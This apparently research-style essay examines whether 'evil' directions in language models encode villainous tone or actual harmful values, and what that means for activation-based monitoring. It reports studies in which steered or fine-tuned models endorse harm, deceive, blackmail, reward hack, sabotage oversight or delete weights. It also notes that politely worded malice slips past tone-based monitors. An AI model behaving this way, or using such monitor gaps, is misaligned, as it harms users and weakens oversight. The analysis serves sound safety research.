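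The statistics also look stronger than they are. The reported effect on the vignettes is d = 10.62, where 1 already counts as large in psychology. The figure is this high because the average rose by 0.77 of a point while the standard deviation across the five trials in each condition was only about 0.07. But the trials repeated the same 12 vignettes, so the standard deviation measures how much the scores vary from run to run, not how much the effect would vary across other situations.

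A more serious difficulty is that steering in reverse made the model endorse more harm. If the latents formed a scale from kind to cruel, it should have endorsed less. Endorsement rose from 20% to 40% in one set of dilemmas and to 36% in the other, and the callousness score rose slightly. Any strong push may disturb the answers to hard dilemmas, but no condition steered with random latents to test this. The chosen strength was also close to the point where the model breaks down. With five latents instead of three, it failed to give a usable answer to three quarters of the vignettes.

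In Berg and Lulla's results, the three latents together raised the vignette score by 0.77, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects (0.19 + 0.34 + 0.32 = 0.85). Berg and Lulla nevertheless report that the combined effect was larger than the sum. A few individual vignettes did respond only to the combination.

### Why deception stayed the same

Steering did not change the scores on the two vignettes about deception, which stayed at the lowest possible value. One vignette is about letting a colleague take the blame, and the other is about hiding a defect in a car. Steering also had no effect in a game where the model knows the payoffs of two options and recommends one to a trusting receiver. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms, and that safety training may have protected honesty in particular.

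The game is poor evidence for this. The Machiavellian instructions changed nearly every other score but not the messages. The model also sent the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, so it may simply have tended to recommend the second option.

The vignettes are more informative because scores on their deception items can change. Under the Machiavellian instructions, the 12 items averaged 4.83, or 58 points out of a possible 60, so each deception item must have scored at least 3. Steering with the three latents did not change the deception scores.

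Fine-tuning on dark traits did increase deception. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on items from dark-trait questionnaires, making a separate version for each trait and one that combined all three. In a similar deception game with three chances to profit from a lie, the unmodified models told 1.03 lies on average, the combined version told 1.44 and the narcissistic version 1.62. Endorsement of harm for little benefit rose from 22% to 44% in the combined version and to 54% in the Machiavellian one. Inducing dark traits can therefore make a model more deceptive, although fine-tuning can alter much more of a model than changing three latents does.

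The training answers in this experiment have no hostile tone. Each one states that the respondent would strongly agree or strongly disagree with an item, and the researchers balanced the two. The Machiavellian set had only 36 examples. A model can learn from such sentences what kind of person would give those answers, but not how to sound hostile. After training, the models answered differently on questionnaires and dilemmas outside the training set, which is hard to explain if dark traits in a model are only a tone.

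In the Machiavellian version, training on a manipulator's opinions also appears to have made the models profess something like sadism, perhaps because manipulation and sadism go together in human writing. The average score for enjoyment of others' suffering fell from 4.64 to 2.39, but Lulla and colleagues appear to score it in the opposite direction from Berg and Lulla, so that a lower number is worse. On the table's scale, the average rose from 1.36 to 3.61, which is past the midpoint. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.33, and a model trained to give extreme answers to one questionnaire may just keep giving them on the next. The researchers did not examine activations, so their results don't show whether the change involved anything like an evil direction.

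### Sounding forgiving and acting on it

A judge may rate a model's answers highly even when the model's choices don't match its words. Sun and Zhang found this mismatch when they steered Qwen2.5-7B towards forgiveness. They built the direction in the usual way, from answers that urged second chances and answers that urged caution about people who had broken trust. They then had the model play games with a partner who had often wronged it, and recorded both the judge's rating of its answer and its decision.

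The forgiveness ratings rose in every game, but in several the decisions became less forgiving. In one of these, a trust game, the model could invest up to $100 with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. After an earlier betrayal, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence in careful steps and sent small sums, around $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and consider the possible gains. The judge rated the steered model's cautious talk of reconciliation as highly forgiving, even though it sent less money than the unsteered model.

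Steering towards altruism made both the model's words and its choices more altruistic, but not always by the same amount. In a game where the model could compensate someone it had harmed, the altruism rating tripled while the payment rose by only half. In the dictator game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, gifts rose from $15 to $55. So a direction built from contrasting answers can alter choices, but the forgiveness results show that one can't infer the size or even the sign of that change from the change in ratings. Steering towards evil could likewise raise the judge's evil score far more than it raises the harm a model would choose to do.

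Some of this may be confusion, since Sun and Zhang found that mismatches between reasoning and final choices were more common at high steering strengths, where the text also became less coherent. They therefore limited the forgiveness experiment to moderate strengths.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined more closely which part of such a contrast changes the model's choice. They told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either a generous or a selfish decision maker, changing only that word, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. The model had not yet written anything, so the tone of its answers could not affect the contrast. The model then gave away an average of 49% of its money under the generous prompt and 22% under the selfish one.

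The researchers selected 2,048 latents that differed between the two prompts and classified some of them by the words they make more probable. "Strategy" latents promote words such as "zero", "split" and "equal". "Sentiment" latents promote words such as "hate", "sad" and "fun", and nine tenths of them are negative. Swapping the strategy latents' activity between the two prompts changed the gifts substantially, but swapping the sentiment latents' activity had little effect.

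This is the most direct evidence that different parts of one contrast can affect a model's emotional wording and its decisions. The word "selfish" changed gloomy and hostile latents that had little to do with how much the model gave. If the same is true of evil, one part of an evil direction may make the prose more bitter while another changes the model's choice. But the classification of latents depends on a word list that the researchers compiled by hand, and a latent can have effects that the words most associated with it don't reveal.

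Zhang and colleagues also combined their latents into a steering vector and tried it in other games. In a trust game, the model invested 16% of its money without steering, 43% when steered towards generosity and 3% when steered towards selfishness. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the vector doesn't just make the model write larger or smaller numbers. Steering towards selfishness lowered gifts steadily, which Sun and Zhang's altruism vector did not do.

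### Hostility as a reason to avoid something

One of the 171 emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is for "hostile". To test its connection with preferences, they wrote 64 activities, asked Claude to choose between every pair, and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They used these comparisons to give each activity an Elo score, a rating also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

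The more strongly an activity's description activated the hostile vector, the lower its Elo score, with a correlation of −0.74. Adding the hostile vector to the tokens of half the activities lowered their scores by 303 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, a drop of that size would reduce an activity's win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to about 15%. Adding the "blissful" vector raised scores by 212 points.

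The steering therefore changed Claude's choices in a setting with no room for emotional language, but it did not make Claude hostile. The researchers added the vector to the description of an option, which presumably made the option seem hostile, and Claude then avoided it. A model that valued harm might have ranked the option higher. The experiment shows that Claude disfavours hostility, and that adding a vector with a sinister name to an option's description can make Claude avoid that option. The vector could affect Claude's behaviour quite differently if the researchers added it while Claude was composing an answer.

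Other results suggest that these vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test message, a cheerful user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When only the dose changed, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail and to reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). These are changes in behavior, not only in tone. But a blackmailer wants something from the victim, and reward hacking may have no victim, so a model could do more of either because it is callous, without wanting anyone to suffer.

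### Choices that would reveal spite

How much a choice reveals about a model's values depends on the payoffs. Using λ for the weight an agent gives to another's payoff, a dictator who gives away x of $100 has the utility

U = (100 − x) + λx = 100 − (1 − λ)x

A dictator who values each dollar the recipient gets at λ times a dollar of their own does best by giving nothing whenever λ is below 1. Spiteful, callous and mildly concerned dictators all keep the whole sum, so steering a model until it gives nothing cannot show that it is spiteful. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the recipient gets four times what the dictator gives up. A dictator in that version gives nothing only if λ is below 0.25, so a gift of zero is more informative, but it still doesn't distinguish callousness from spite.

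Sun and Zhang included one game that could show a preference for harming the other player. The model can pay $5 to make the other player lose $15, which is worthwhile only if λ, the weight the model places on the other player's payoff, is below −1/3.

| Choice | Value of λ at which an agent makes it |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | Below 1 |
| Keep everything when gifts quadruple | Below 0.25 |
| Pay $5 so that the other loses $15 | Below −0.33 |

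This was one of the games in which steering towards forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving. The model could have had reasons other than spite to punish the other player, who had taken $15 more than a fair share. Punishment changes their holdings from $25 for the model and $40 for the other player to $20 and $25. Someone who dislikes unequal shares might pay for that, as might someone who thinks cheats should lose what they took. At most, the choice would show vengefulness. It also resulted from steering with a forgiveness direction, and there is no reason to expect an evil direction to have the same effect.

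Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, steered Llama-3-8B towards competitiveness, a trait that is closer to spite by definition. A competitive agent maximises the difference between its own payoff and its partner's, so it gives its partner's payoff a weight (λ) of −1. The model chose between pairs of payoffs for itself and an anonymous partner. Steering raised its competitiveness score from 0.26 to 0.46 with no mention of the trait in the prompt. Naming the trait in the instructions raised it to 0.58.

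The researchers describe this game as zero-sum, however. If the two payoffs always add up to a fixed total S, then

U = own payoff + λ(S − own payoff) = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λS

and every agent with λ below 1 takes the larger share for itself. Competitive and selfish agents would then behave identically. The scores for the two traits did differ, so the payoffs may not have been strictly zero-sum, but a higher competitiveness score doesn't establish that the model gave up anything to leave its partner worse off.

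The evidence therefore supports callousness better than spite. The clearest changes under the dark-trait latents were in disregard for others' feelings and in acts that benefit the chooser, and the altruism experiments show that steering can lower how much a model gives. The results for the hostile vector and the forgiveness direction show neither callousness nor spite.

Most of the evidence that models value harm comes from their own statements. The dark-trait latents made the model say it enjoyed others' suffering more, but so did the keyword latents, which didn't change its responses to the vignettes. The Kross persona comes closest to showing an actual preference, because its instructions make cruelty an end in itself and harmful exchanges then scored higher on the preference direction. But Kross gave up nothing by choosing a harmful task over a harmless one, and a persona that merely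 preferred the tasks in its job description would have made the same choices.

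## Tests that hold the harmful choice fixed and vary the tone

Steering experiments have changed what models choose, but they used directions related to the evil direction, so we can't tell from them how much of the evil direction itself is tone. Measuring that requires a crossed design, which combines every tone with both harmful and harmless acts. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used one on an evil or cruelty direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared three text formats, but this wasn't a crossed design, because within each format the evil examples differed from the harmless ones in both tone and conduct.

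### Why the two extremes are not enough

The usual contrast compares answers that have a villainous tone, harmful content, compliance and perhaps a liking for harm with answers that have none of these. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) contains a short proof that such data can't settle which attribute is responsible for the difference. If every item has either all or none of four yes-or-no attributes, a model in which the first attribute accounts for the whole difference fits the data perfectly, and so does a model in which the second attribute accounts for it.

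A crossed design adds the missing combinations. Suppose that researchers measure the following mean projections on an evil direction (the numbers are invented).

| | Plain tone | Villainous tone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless act | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful act | 1 | 5.5 |

The tone effect is the average change from plain to villainous with the act held fixed, and the harm effect is the average change from harmless to harmful with the tone held fixed:

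tone effect = [(4 − 0) + (5.5 − 1)] / 2 = 4.25

harm effect = [(1 − 0) + (5.5 − 4)] / 2 = 1.25

The interaction is the amount by which the harm effect differs between the two tones:

interaction = (5.5 − 4) − (1 − 0) = 0.5

The usual contrast compares only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 5.5. This difference is the sum of the tone and harm effects, and tone accounts for 77% of it. Tone's share depends slightly on how one treats the interaction, which these formulas split equally between the two effects. The share is 73% if tone is measured on harmless acts and 82% if it is measured on harmful ones.

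### A crossed design for another direction

The nearest published example concerns how a model expects its answer to be graded. The online post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, derived from prompts saying that a script would check the answer and prompts saying that a person would rate it. Steering towards script grading made the model more likely to kill someone or leak secrets in test scenarios.

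The post's "automated grading" vector came from prompts that contrasted a script with a person. A commenter noticed that the prompts also differed in what was graded, because the script checked whether the answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. The commenter wrote prompts for the two missing combinations, a machine that rates quality and a person who checks correctness, and used all four to compute a direction for each factor. The post's vector had a cosine of 0.76 with the correctness direction, 0.66 with the machine direction, and only 0.12 with the interaction between the two factors. The vector was therefore a fairly even mixture of correctness checking and machine grading, although its name described only machine grading.

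The commenter then removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered with what was left. At low strength, reversing the steering along the correctness direction changed the leaking rate from 50% to 92%. Steering either way along the machine direction left the rate at 72%, but had more effect on reward hacking. A random vector moved the leaking rate by 16 points at this strength and by 46 points at three times the strength, so only the low-strength figures for harm are usable.

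In this quick exercise with 48 tasks, the post's vector was almost perpendicular to a direction for ruthless versus ethical instructions (cosine 0.02), but steering with it still changed how often the model chose to kill. A low cosine with malice therefore doesn't guarantee that steering is harmless, so experiments on evil need to measure the model's choices as well as the angles between vectors.

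### One act in five tones

To test an evil direction, researchers would pair a harmful act with a harmless one on the same subject and write each in several tones. Here is one pair for the lost wallet.

| Tone | Harmless act | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Take the wallet back next door with the cash in it. | Keep the cash and throw the wallet away. |
| Cordial | How lovely that you found it! Do take it back next door, cash and all. | How lovely that you found it! Do keep the cash and throw the wallet away. |
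| Insulting | Take it back next door, cash and all, you dithering halfwit. | Keep the cash and throw the wallet away, you dithering halfwit. |
| Darkly comic | Take it back, cash and all. "Wallet thief" looks terrible on a gravestone. | Keep the cash and throw the wallet away. He can't take it with him anyway. |
| Villainous | Yes, carry it to his door, every last note inside, and let him tremble with gratitude. | Yes, take every last note, and cast the empty wallet into the dark. |

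Using five tones helps identify which kind of tone matters. If the insulting versions score as high as the villainous ones, ordinary rudeness is enough to produce a high score. If only the villainous ones score high, the direction has more to do with theatrical menace. Given the dread experiment, a gloomy version and a strange but cheerful one would also be worth adding.

The acts should cover many subjects and degrees of harm. Otherwise, what looks like an effect of harm may be an effect of one subject, such as theft. Researchers would compute the evil direction in the usual way from other questions, then run the unsteered model on these finished texts as if they were its own answers.

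In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models. As a control, they changed users' insults to the model into insults to themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Across three kinds of abuse, average projections onto the direction fell from between 0.25 and 0.70 standard deviations above the mean to between −0.15 and 0.19. The words hardly changed, so wording alone can't explain the drop.

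An equivalent pair for cruelty would be "I enjoyed watching him beg" and "He enjoyed watching me beg". If both score the same, the direction tracks whether the text contains cruelty, not whether the speaker is cruel. Models can represent this difference, at least for kindness. Sun and Zhang built one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others, and found them partly distinct.

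Tagliabue and colleagues also wrote sentences about injuries in which the person feels nothing. These scored well below painful injuries but above every other control, so the direction partly responded to injury as well as pain. Accidents could be a similar control for cruelty, because a description of a car crash caused by failed brakes includes harm without malice.

### Checking that only the tone changed

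Language models could produce thousands of such versions, but they tend to change more than the instructions ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem with reward models, which score answers during training. When they had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of a text, it also corrected the typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixed two effects. Their solution is to rewrite twice. For tone, one would turn a plain text into a villainous one, turn that back into a plain one, and compare the projections s of the two rewrites:

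tone effect = s(villainous rewrite) − s(plain rewrite of the villainous rewrite)

GPT-4o has tidied the spelling in both texts, so the tidying doesn't affect the comparison. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, between two rewrites of one scientific paper that push its rhetoric in opposite directions. An experiment on evil could compare cordial and insulting rewrites in the same way.

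Double rewriting gives the right answer if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects simply add to the effect under study. With villainous prose, the changes probably depend on the direction. A model may add a threat to make the text sound villainous and remove it to make the text sound plain, in which case the threat's effect doesn't cancel. Even the villainous advice to return the wallet changes more than the tone, because "let him tremble" hints that the speaker enjoys having power over the neighbour.

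*VoirDire* (2026), a method for correcting the scores of language-model judges, puts a limit on the damage. It uses paired rewrites to estimate which directions are sensitive to an irrelevant attribute. If θ is the angle between the estimated and true directions, then

sin θ ≤ 2ρ / λ*

where ρ is the strength of the unwanted changes and λ* is the strength of the weakest real effect, both measured as mean squared changes. If the unwanted changes are a tenth as strong, the estimate is off by at most about 12 degrees. If they are half as strong, the formula guarantees nothing.

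People therefore have to check the rewrites. Raters will notice the tone of what they read, but they needn't know the study's purpose or see more than one version of each act. One rater could summarize in a few plain words what the reader is told to do, and a second could judge the severity from that summary alone. If the second rater judges the summaries of the villainous versions to be more severe, the rewriting has changed the act.

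Raters should judge tone separately. The politeness rubric in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) would suit this, because it is based on how a request would sound to a typical recipient, "not the writer's intent". Gupta and colleagues also recommend reporting how well human raters agree and auditing any language-model judge for sensitivity to surface features. That audit is especially important for an evil direction, because a judge that scores villainous prose as more harmful would again confound tone with harm.

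### Harm on request and harm unprompted

Breaking a model's refusals can explain why it helps with harm that a user requests, but not why it suggests emptying a neighbour's bank account to someone who only asked about a lost wallet. The design should include both prompts that request harm and prompts that don't. Combined with two acts and five tones, these make 20 kinds of text.

When a user requests harm, a harmless answer usually has to decline, so the harm effect includes the difference between refusing and complying. Innocent questions remove this difference because neither answer is a refusal. If the harm effect is large for harmful requests and near zero for innocent questions, the direction mainly reflects complying with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

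Nadaf made a similar comparison in research on emergent misalignment, using insecure code that the user had requested and insecure code the user had not. Nadaf measured how much a training step on each dataset would shift the model's answers to the same test questions. The unrequested code had the larger effect in 69% of 75 clusters of questions. But ordinary chat data scored slightly higher than the insecure code on the raw measure, so Nadaf drew conclusions about intent only from datasets with matching content.

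Nadaf's figures also show how much matching can improve precision. The effect size was 0.50 when each question served as its own comparison, but only 0.08 when the same data counted as two unrelated samples. An experimenter would need just over 30 matched pairs, or about 2,400 unmatched items on each side, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers testing an evil direction should therefore compare versions of the same act. They should also compute the uncertainty over acts, because fifty rewrites of the wallet story still cover only one act.

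### Reading the projection at a single letter

Averaging the projection over a whole answer favours tone. A second measurement could therefore add a plainly worded question after the text, asking which of two acts the speaker recommends, and take the projection only at the answer, "A" or "B". The letter has no tone, so if the projection there still depends on the tone of the text, the model is maintaining something like a mood or a character beyond the villainous words.

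The result can depend on which tokens researchers measure. In Tagliabue and colleagues' experiment, the painless injuries looked more like the other controls when the researchers averaged over all tokens than when they used only the last one. They suspect that, at the last token, the model had only just processed the words saying there was no pain.

The harmful option must be "A" as often as "B", or the direction may appear to favour harm when it favours a letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) includes a measure that deals with the same problem during steering. It uses matched pairs of contexts that call for different answers, and records how much steering widens the gap between them:

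G = [r(H) − r(L)] after steering − [r(H) − r(L)] before steering

Here r is the model's preference for one label over the other, and H and L are the two contexts. If steering raises r by 2 in both contexts, G is zero. G is positive only if steering makes the model distinguish more sharply between the contexts.

Every projection also needs a baseline. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, with any given difference between activations. If the activations for the harmful and harmless texts differ by a vector of length 20, a random direction would typically show a "harm effect" of about 0.33. An effect of 0.4 would not stand out from this baseline, but 1.25 would. A text encoder applied to the same texts, as in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, would show how much of the effect is predictable from the wording.

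The most informative comparison is with a direction for tone alone. *SteerX* (2025) describes a method for personalising a model's answers, and its procedure for style is easy to adapt. With the task held fixed, the procedure subtracts the activations for a style-neutral answer from those for an answer in the user's own style, then averages the differences. For villainous tone, one would subtract the activations for the plain harmless texts from those for the villainous harmless ones. The resulting direction contains no difference in the act, provided the rewriting changed only the tone.

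A cosine between this tone direction and the evil direction is hard to interpret without knowing how each one was built. *The Pain Axis* reports a cosine of 0.21 between pain and negative emotion when controls that included negative emotion were subtracted from the pain sentences, and 0.77 when both were compared with neutral text. A similar choice could make an evil direction look mostly independent of tone or mostly the same as it.

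### Steering without the tone

Once researchers have a tone direction u, they can remove it from the evil direction v, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with directions from neutral text. They would then steer with v, u and the remainder v′ separately to see which changes the model's choices. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) similarly recommends building a separate direction for each concept and testing each one alone whenever a contrast seems to mix several concepts.

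Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested such a removal on a confound they had planted. They built steering vectors for ten concepts, with about 90% of the examples coming from one cluster of topics. This imbalance reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction in the same way raised it to 0.583. Their own method, which filters out directions in which the other concepts vary and doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543.

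So removing a known confound can work well. But Xenos and colleagues chose the topics independently of the concepts, whereas villainous tone and cruelty tend to occur together in the text that models learn from. Xenos and colleagues also cite evidence that two perpendicular directions can still affect each other's behaviour, so steering with v′ may bring back some of the tone. Researchers would have to check the steered text for this.

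Tone may also take up more than one direction. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that, in all 21 comparisons, the differences between activations with a trait and paired activations with its opposite spread over more directions than the activations with the trait alone. Removing a single average direction could therefore leave much of the villainous tone in place. Projecting the crossed texts onto v′ would test this, since the tone effect there should be close to zero if the removal worked.

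The steering test should use plain choices without a character description. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering moved forced-choice answers in steps, and that it had no effect once the prompt described an extrovert. A null result in a model already prompted to play a villain would therefore be weak evidence about the direction. Because answers move in steps, recording the probability of each answer letter is better than recording only the letter the model picks.

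Even a clear increase in harmful choices wouldn't show that a direction encodes cruelty, because steering with a pain direction can cause one too. Tagliabue and colleagues steered three Qwen2.5 models with a pain direction and let them press buttons. The models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without steering. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Random and fear vectors of the same length had much less effect.

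The researchers had fine-tuned these models not to deny feeling pain, which may have altered other behaviour. They interpret the choices as a breakdown in harm avoidance more than an attempt to escape pain. The same explanation could also apply to an evil direction, particularly one that responds to dread. The test therefore needs pain and sadness vectors as controls, and choices that a model that prefers harm would make differently from one that has only stopped avoiding it.

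### Changing the stakes by changing a number

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages about taking Tylenol in which only the dose changed. One template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Such messages can vary the stakes while barely changing the wording.

A template for harm could read, "If you press the button, you lose $c and a stranger loses $20." If λ is the weight the chooser gives to the stranger's payoff, pressing changes the chooser's utility by −c − 20λ, so the chooser presses when λ is below −c/20.

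| Effect on the chooser | λ at which it presses |
|---|---|
| Gains $1 | Below 0.05 |
| Loses $1 | Below −0.05 |
| Loses $5 | Below −0.25 |
| Loses $10 | Below −0.5 |

A callous model presses only in the first row. If a steered model keeps pressing as the price rises, the price at which it stops is an estimate of how spiteful it is. Repeating the series in a villainous tone would show whether the model is willing to pay more when the prompt invites drama.

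Steering might also just make the model careless about numbers. Experimenters could detect this by adding a version in which the $20 is play money that belongs to nobody, or by asking the model afterwards who lost what. The instructions should also rule out any later benefit from pressing. In some trials, the stranger should be a cheat, to test for vengefulness.

A harder problem is that a model doesn't really lose $5. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) suggests a way to measure something closer to effort. Models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and in some trials the prompt said that success would have harmful consequences. Work from those trials won only 40.5% of a judge's comparisons with work from an otherwise similar competition that had no such consequences. The models apparently did worse work when doing well would cause harm.

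This figure should be close to 50% for a callous model and higher for a spiteful one, because success brings about something the spiteful model favours. Translation is a suitable task because a translation's tone has little to do with villainy. Steering alone can degrade writing, so both sides of the comparison would have to come from the steered model. Harmful consequences might also lower the figure by distracting a model without making it any less willing.

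Plainly worded instructions could supply a direction for spite. In their payoff games, Wang and colleagues told the model in one condition to prioritise "maximizing your relative advantage over the other player" and in another to prioritise "maximizing your own payoff". The first instruction describes an agent with λ = −1 and the second an agent with λ = 0, and neither has a hostile tone. They used the instructions only as a benchmark for steering, but subtracting the activations under the second from those under the first would give a direction from callousness to spite. The usual contrast of malice with benevolence can't isolate that direction.

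### When the correction removes too much

Subtracting tone may also remove part of what the model represents about the wish to harm, because tone is evidence of that wish. Somebody who gloats over a theft is more likely to have wanted the victim to suffer than somebody who recommends it flatly. In research on refusal, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found that more closely matched contrasts gave purer directions that no longer had any effect.

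Plain wording can carry a tone too. When Sun and Zhang steered a model away from altruism in the dictator game, it used the word "utility" an average of 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 without steering. Callousness may have its own tone, more like an economics textbook than a villain's speech. If so, the plain versions of harmful advice could sound more callous than their writers intended.

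*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) states that such a correction can succeed only if the attributes being controlled for do not fully predict the attribute whose effect is being measured. If every text with a villainous tone in a sample were malicious and every plain one harmless, controlling for tone would leave no differences in malice to study. The design therefore needs polite villains and melodramatic benefactors. The paper proposes controlling for features that capture most of the confounding without completely predicting the attribute of interest.

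The effects of harm and tone may also not be additive. Suppose the harmful villainous texts had a mean projection of 8 instead of 5.5, with the other three cells unchanged. Harm would then raise the projection by 1 in plain text and by 4 in villainous text, an interaction of 3. The average harm effect, 2.5, would not describe either kind of text. Researchers should therefore report all four cells rather than subtract a fixed amount for tone.

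### What each result would mean

With the invented projections of 0, 4, 1 and 5.5, the tone effect is too large for a direction that encodes only values. The harm effect of 1.25 would also be evidence against a direction that encodes only tone, if it exceeded the random controls and also appeared in the unprompted cases. The full set of tests can distinguish more possibilities than these two.

| Account | Harm effect with tone fixed | Choices when steering without tone | Pressing at a cost of $5 |
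|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Near zero | No change | No |
| Value, callous version | Clear in every tone | More harm that pays | No |
| Value, spiteful version | Clear in every tone | More harm, paid or not | Yes, if λ is below −0.25 |
| Whole character | Clear, perhaps larger in a villainous tone | Smaller change than with the full direction | Depends on the character |
| Refusal-breaking | Clear only for requested harm | More compliance with harmful requests | No |

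The interaction matters most for the whole-character account. A villainous voice alone could belong to a pantomime actor, and a theft alone to an ordinary thief, but together they point strongly to a villain. A model that infers who is speaking might therefore show a large positive interaction. An interaction of 0.5 would be only weak support, and finding none wouldn't refute the account, since the effects of the two clues could also be additive.

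The most disputable result would be that the full direction changes the model's choices but the version without tone doesn't. A defender of the value account could say that the subtraction removed more than tone. Steering with the tone direction alone would help settle this. If it also makes the model choose harm in plainly worded tasks, then making the model sound like a villain also makes it choose like one, as the whole-character account predicts. If it changes only the prose, the choices depend on tone combined with something else, and the subtraction broke up that combination.

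## What the answer changes for monitoring and steering

Researchers already use evil directions to monitor and steer models, although no crossed experiment has settled what those directions encode. Even a direction that mostly encodes tone could be useful if harmful conduct usually comes with a hostile tone. But a monitor based on such a direction would wrongly flag horror fiction and dark jokes, and would miss malice expressed politely. Suppressing the direction to steer a model could also remove the hostile tone without stopping the harmful conduct.

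### False alarms and misses

The invented projections from the crossed design illustrate how often such a monitor would err. They were 0 for plain harmless text, 1 for plain harmful text, 4 for villainous harmless text and 5.5 for villainous harmful text. Suppose the readings in each group have a standard deviation of 1 and the monitor checks 10,000 answers. Of the 9,900 harmless answers, 300 sound villainous because users asked for fiction or jokes. Of the 100 harmful answers, 60 sound villainous and 40 are plain.

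| Threshold | Answers flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | About 400 | 63 | 37 |
| 0.5 | About 3,350 | 88 | 12 |

At the higher threshold, 63 of the 400 flagged answers are harmful, compared with about 4 in 400 answers picked at random. So the monitor is a useful filter, although about 280 of the flagged answers are fiction or jokes. Nearly all of the 37 harmful answers it misses are plainly worded. Lowering the threshold catches most of these, but then reviewers have to check a third of all answers.

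Misses are a more serious problem than false alarms because a reader can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but nobody looks at an answer that the monitor didn't flag. Misses would also become more common if people adapted to the monitor, since anyone who wanted harmful help could ask for it politely.

Measured error rates for an evil direction come from a different task, checking whether fine-tuning is making a model misaligned. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined 468 snapshots of four models taken during training. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers to standard questions were misaligned. A monitor based on how far training had moved the model along an evil direction missed 8 of the 217 dangerous snapshots (3.7%) and wrongly flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones (25.5%).

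The researchers' own monitor combined seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, using a random forest, a method that can learn complicated combinations of readings. It missed 4 dangerous snapshots and raised 5 false alarms. A simple linear formula using the same seven directions missed 36, raised 53 false alarms, and ranked the snapshots about as well as the evil direction alone. The evil direction therefore carried a lot of information about misalignment, whatever it encodes.

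Nghiem and colleagues also tried seven directions for manner and style, such as formality, humour and warmth. Even a random forest using these directions missed 36.9% of the dangerous snapshots, so ordinary differences in manner are a poor guide to misalignment. But none of the seven represented hostility or menace, so the result doesn't show how well a direction for a purely villainous tone would detect misalignment.

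Checking whether training has changed a model avoids much of the problem with fiction, because it compares models rather than texts. If researchers give a model the same prompts before and after training, any fiction among them raises both readings, so its effect mostly cancels out. A direction could be too sensitive to tone to judge a single answer and still be good at detecting such a change.

### The toxic persona latent as an early warning

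The best evidence that a theatrical direction can be useful comes from OpenAI's toxic persona latent, which brings out a comically evil character in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on different datasets and measured how much the latent's average activation over 44 prompts rose. The rise perfectly separated the models that became misaligned from those that didn't.

The researchers then mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions, always using 6,000 in total. Behavioural tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% was bad, although the models' misalignment scores were still zero. The bad health advice was subtly wrong and fairly technical, so the latent was responding to training data that wasn't theatrical.

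The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. A monitor that detected only a villain's voice in the training data would probably not have flagged either dataset. The whole-character account explains the result better, since bad advice and cheating are both evidence of a bad character.

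The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues chose the latent by looking for those whose activation rose most in misaligned models. The results for the data mixtures and the cheating model are stronger evidence, because they didn't use those results to choose the latent.

The latent gave "early warning" in the sense that it rose at a lower proportion of bad data than misalignment did. The models trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned, while other models trained on more bad data did. Wang and colleagues did not show that the latent rises before a given model starts to misbehave. An alarm at 5% might therefore count as a false one if the aim is to flag misaligned models, but it is what a developer would want for finding contaminated training data.

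Nghiem and colleagues compared the timing of their seven-direction monitor with that of a behavioural test in 24 training runs that ended in misalignment. The monitor raised the alarm before the test crossed the threshold in 4 runs, at the same snapshot in 16 and afterwards in 4. It took little compute and was useful for deciding when to run a full test, but it rarely gave advance warning.

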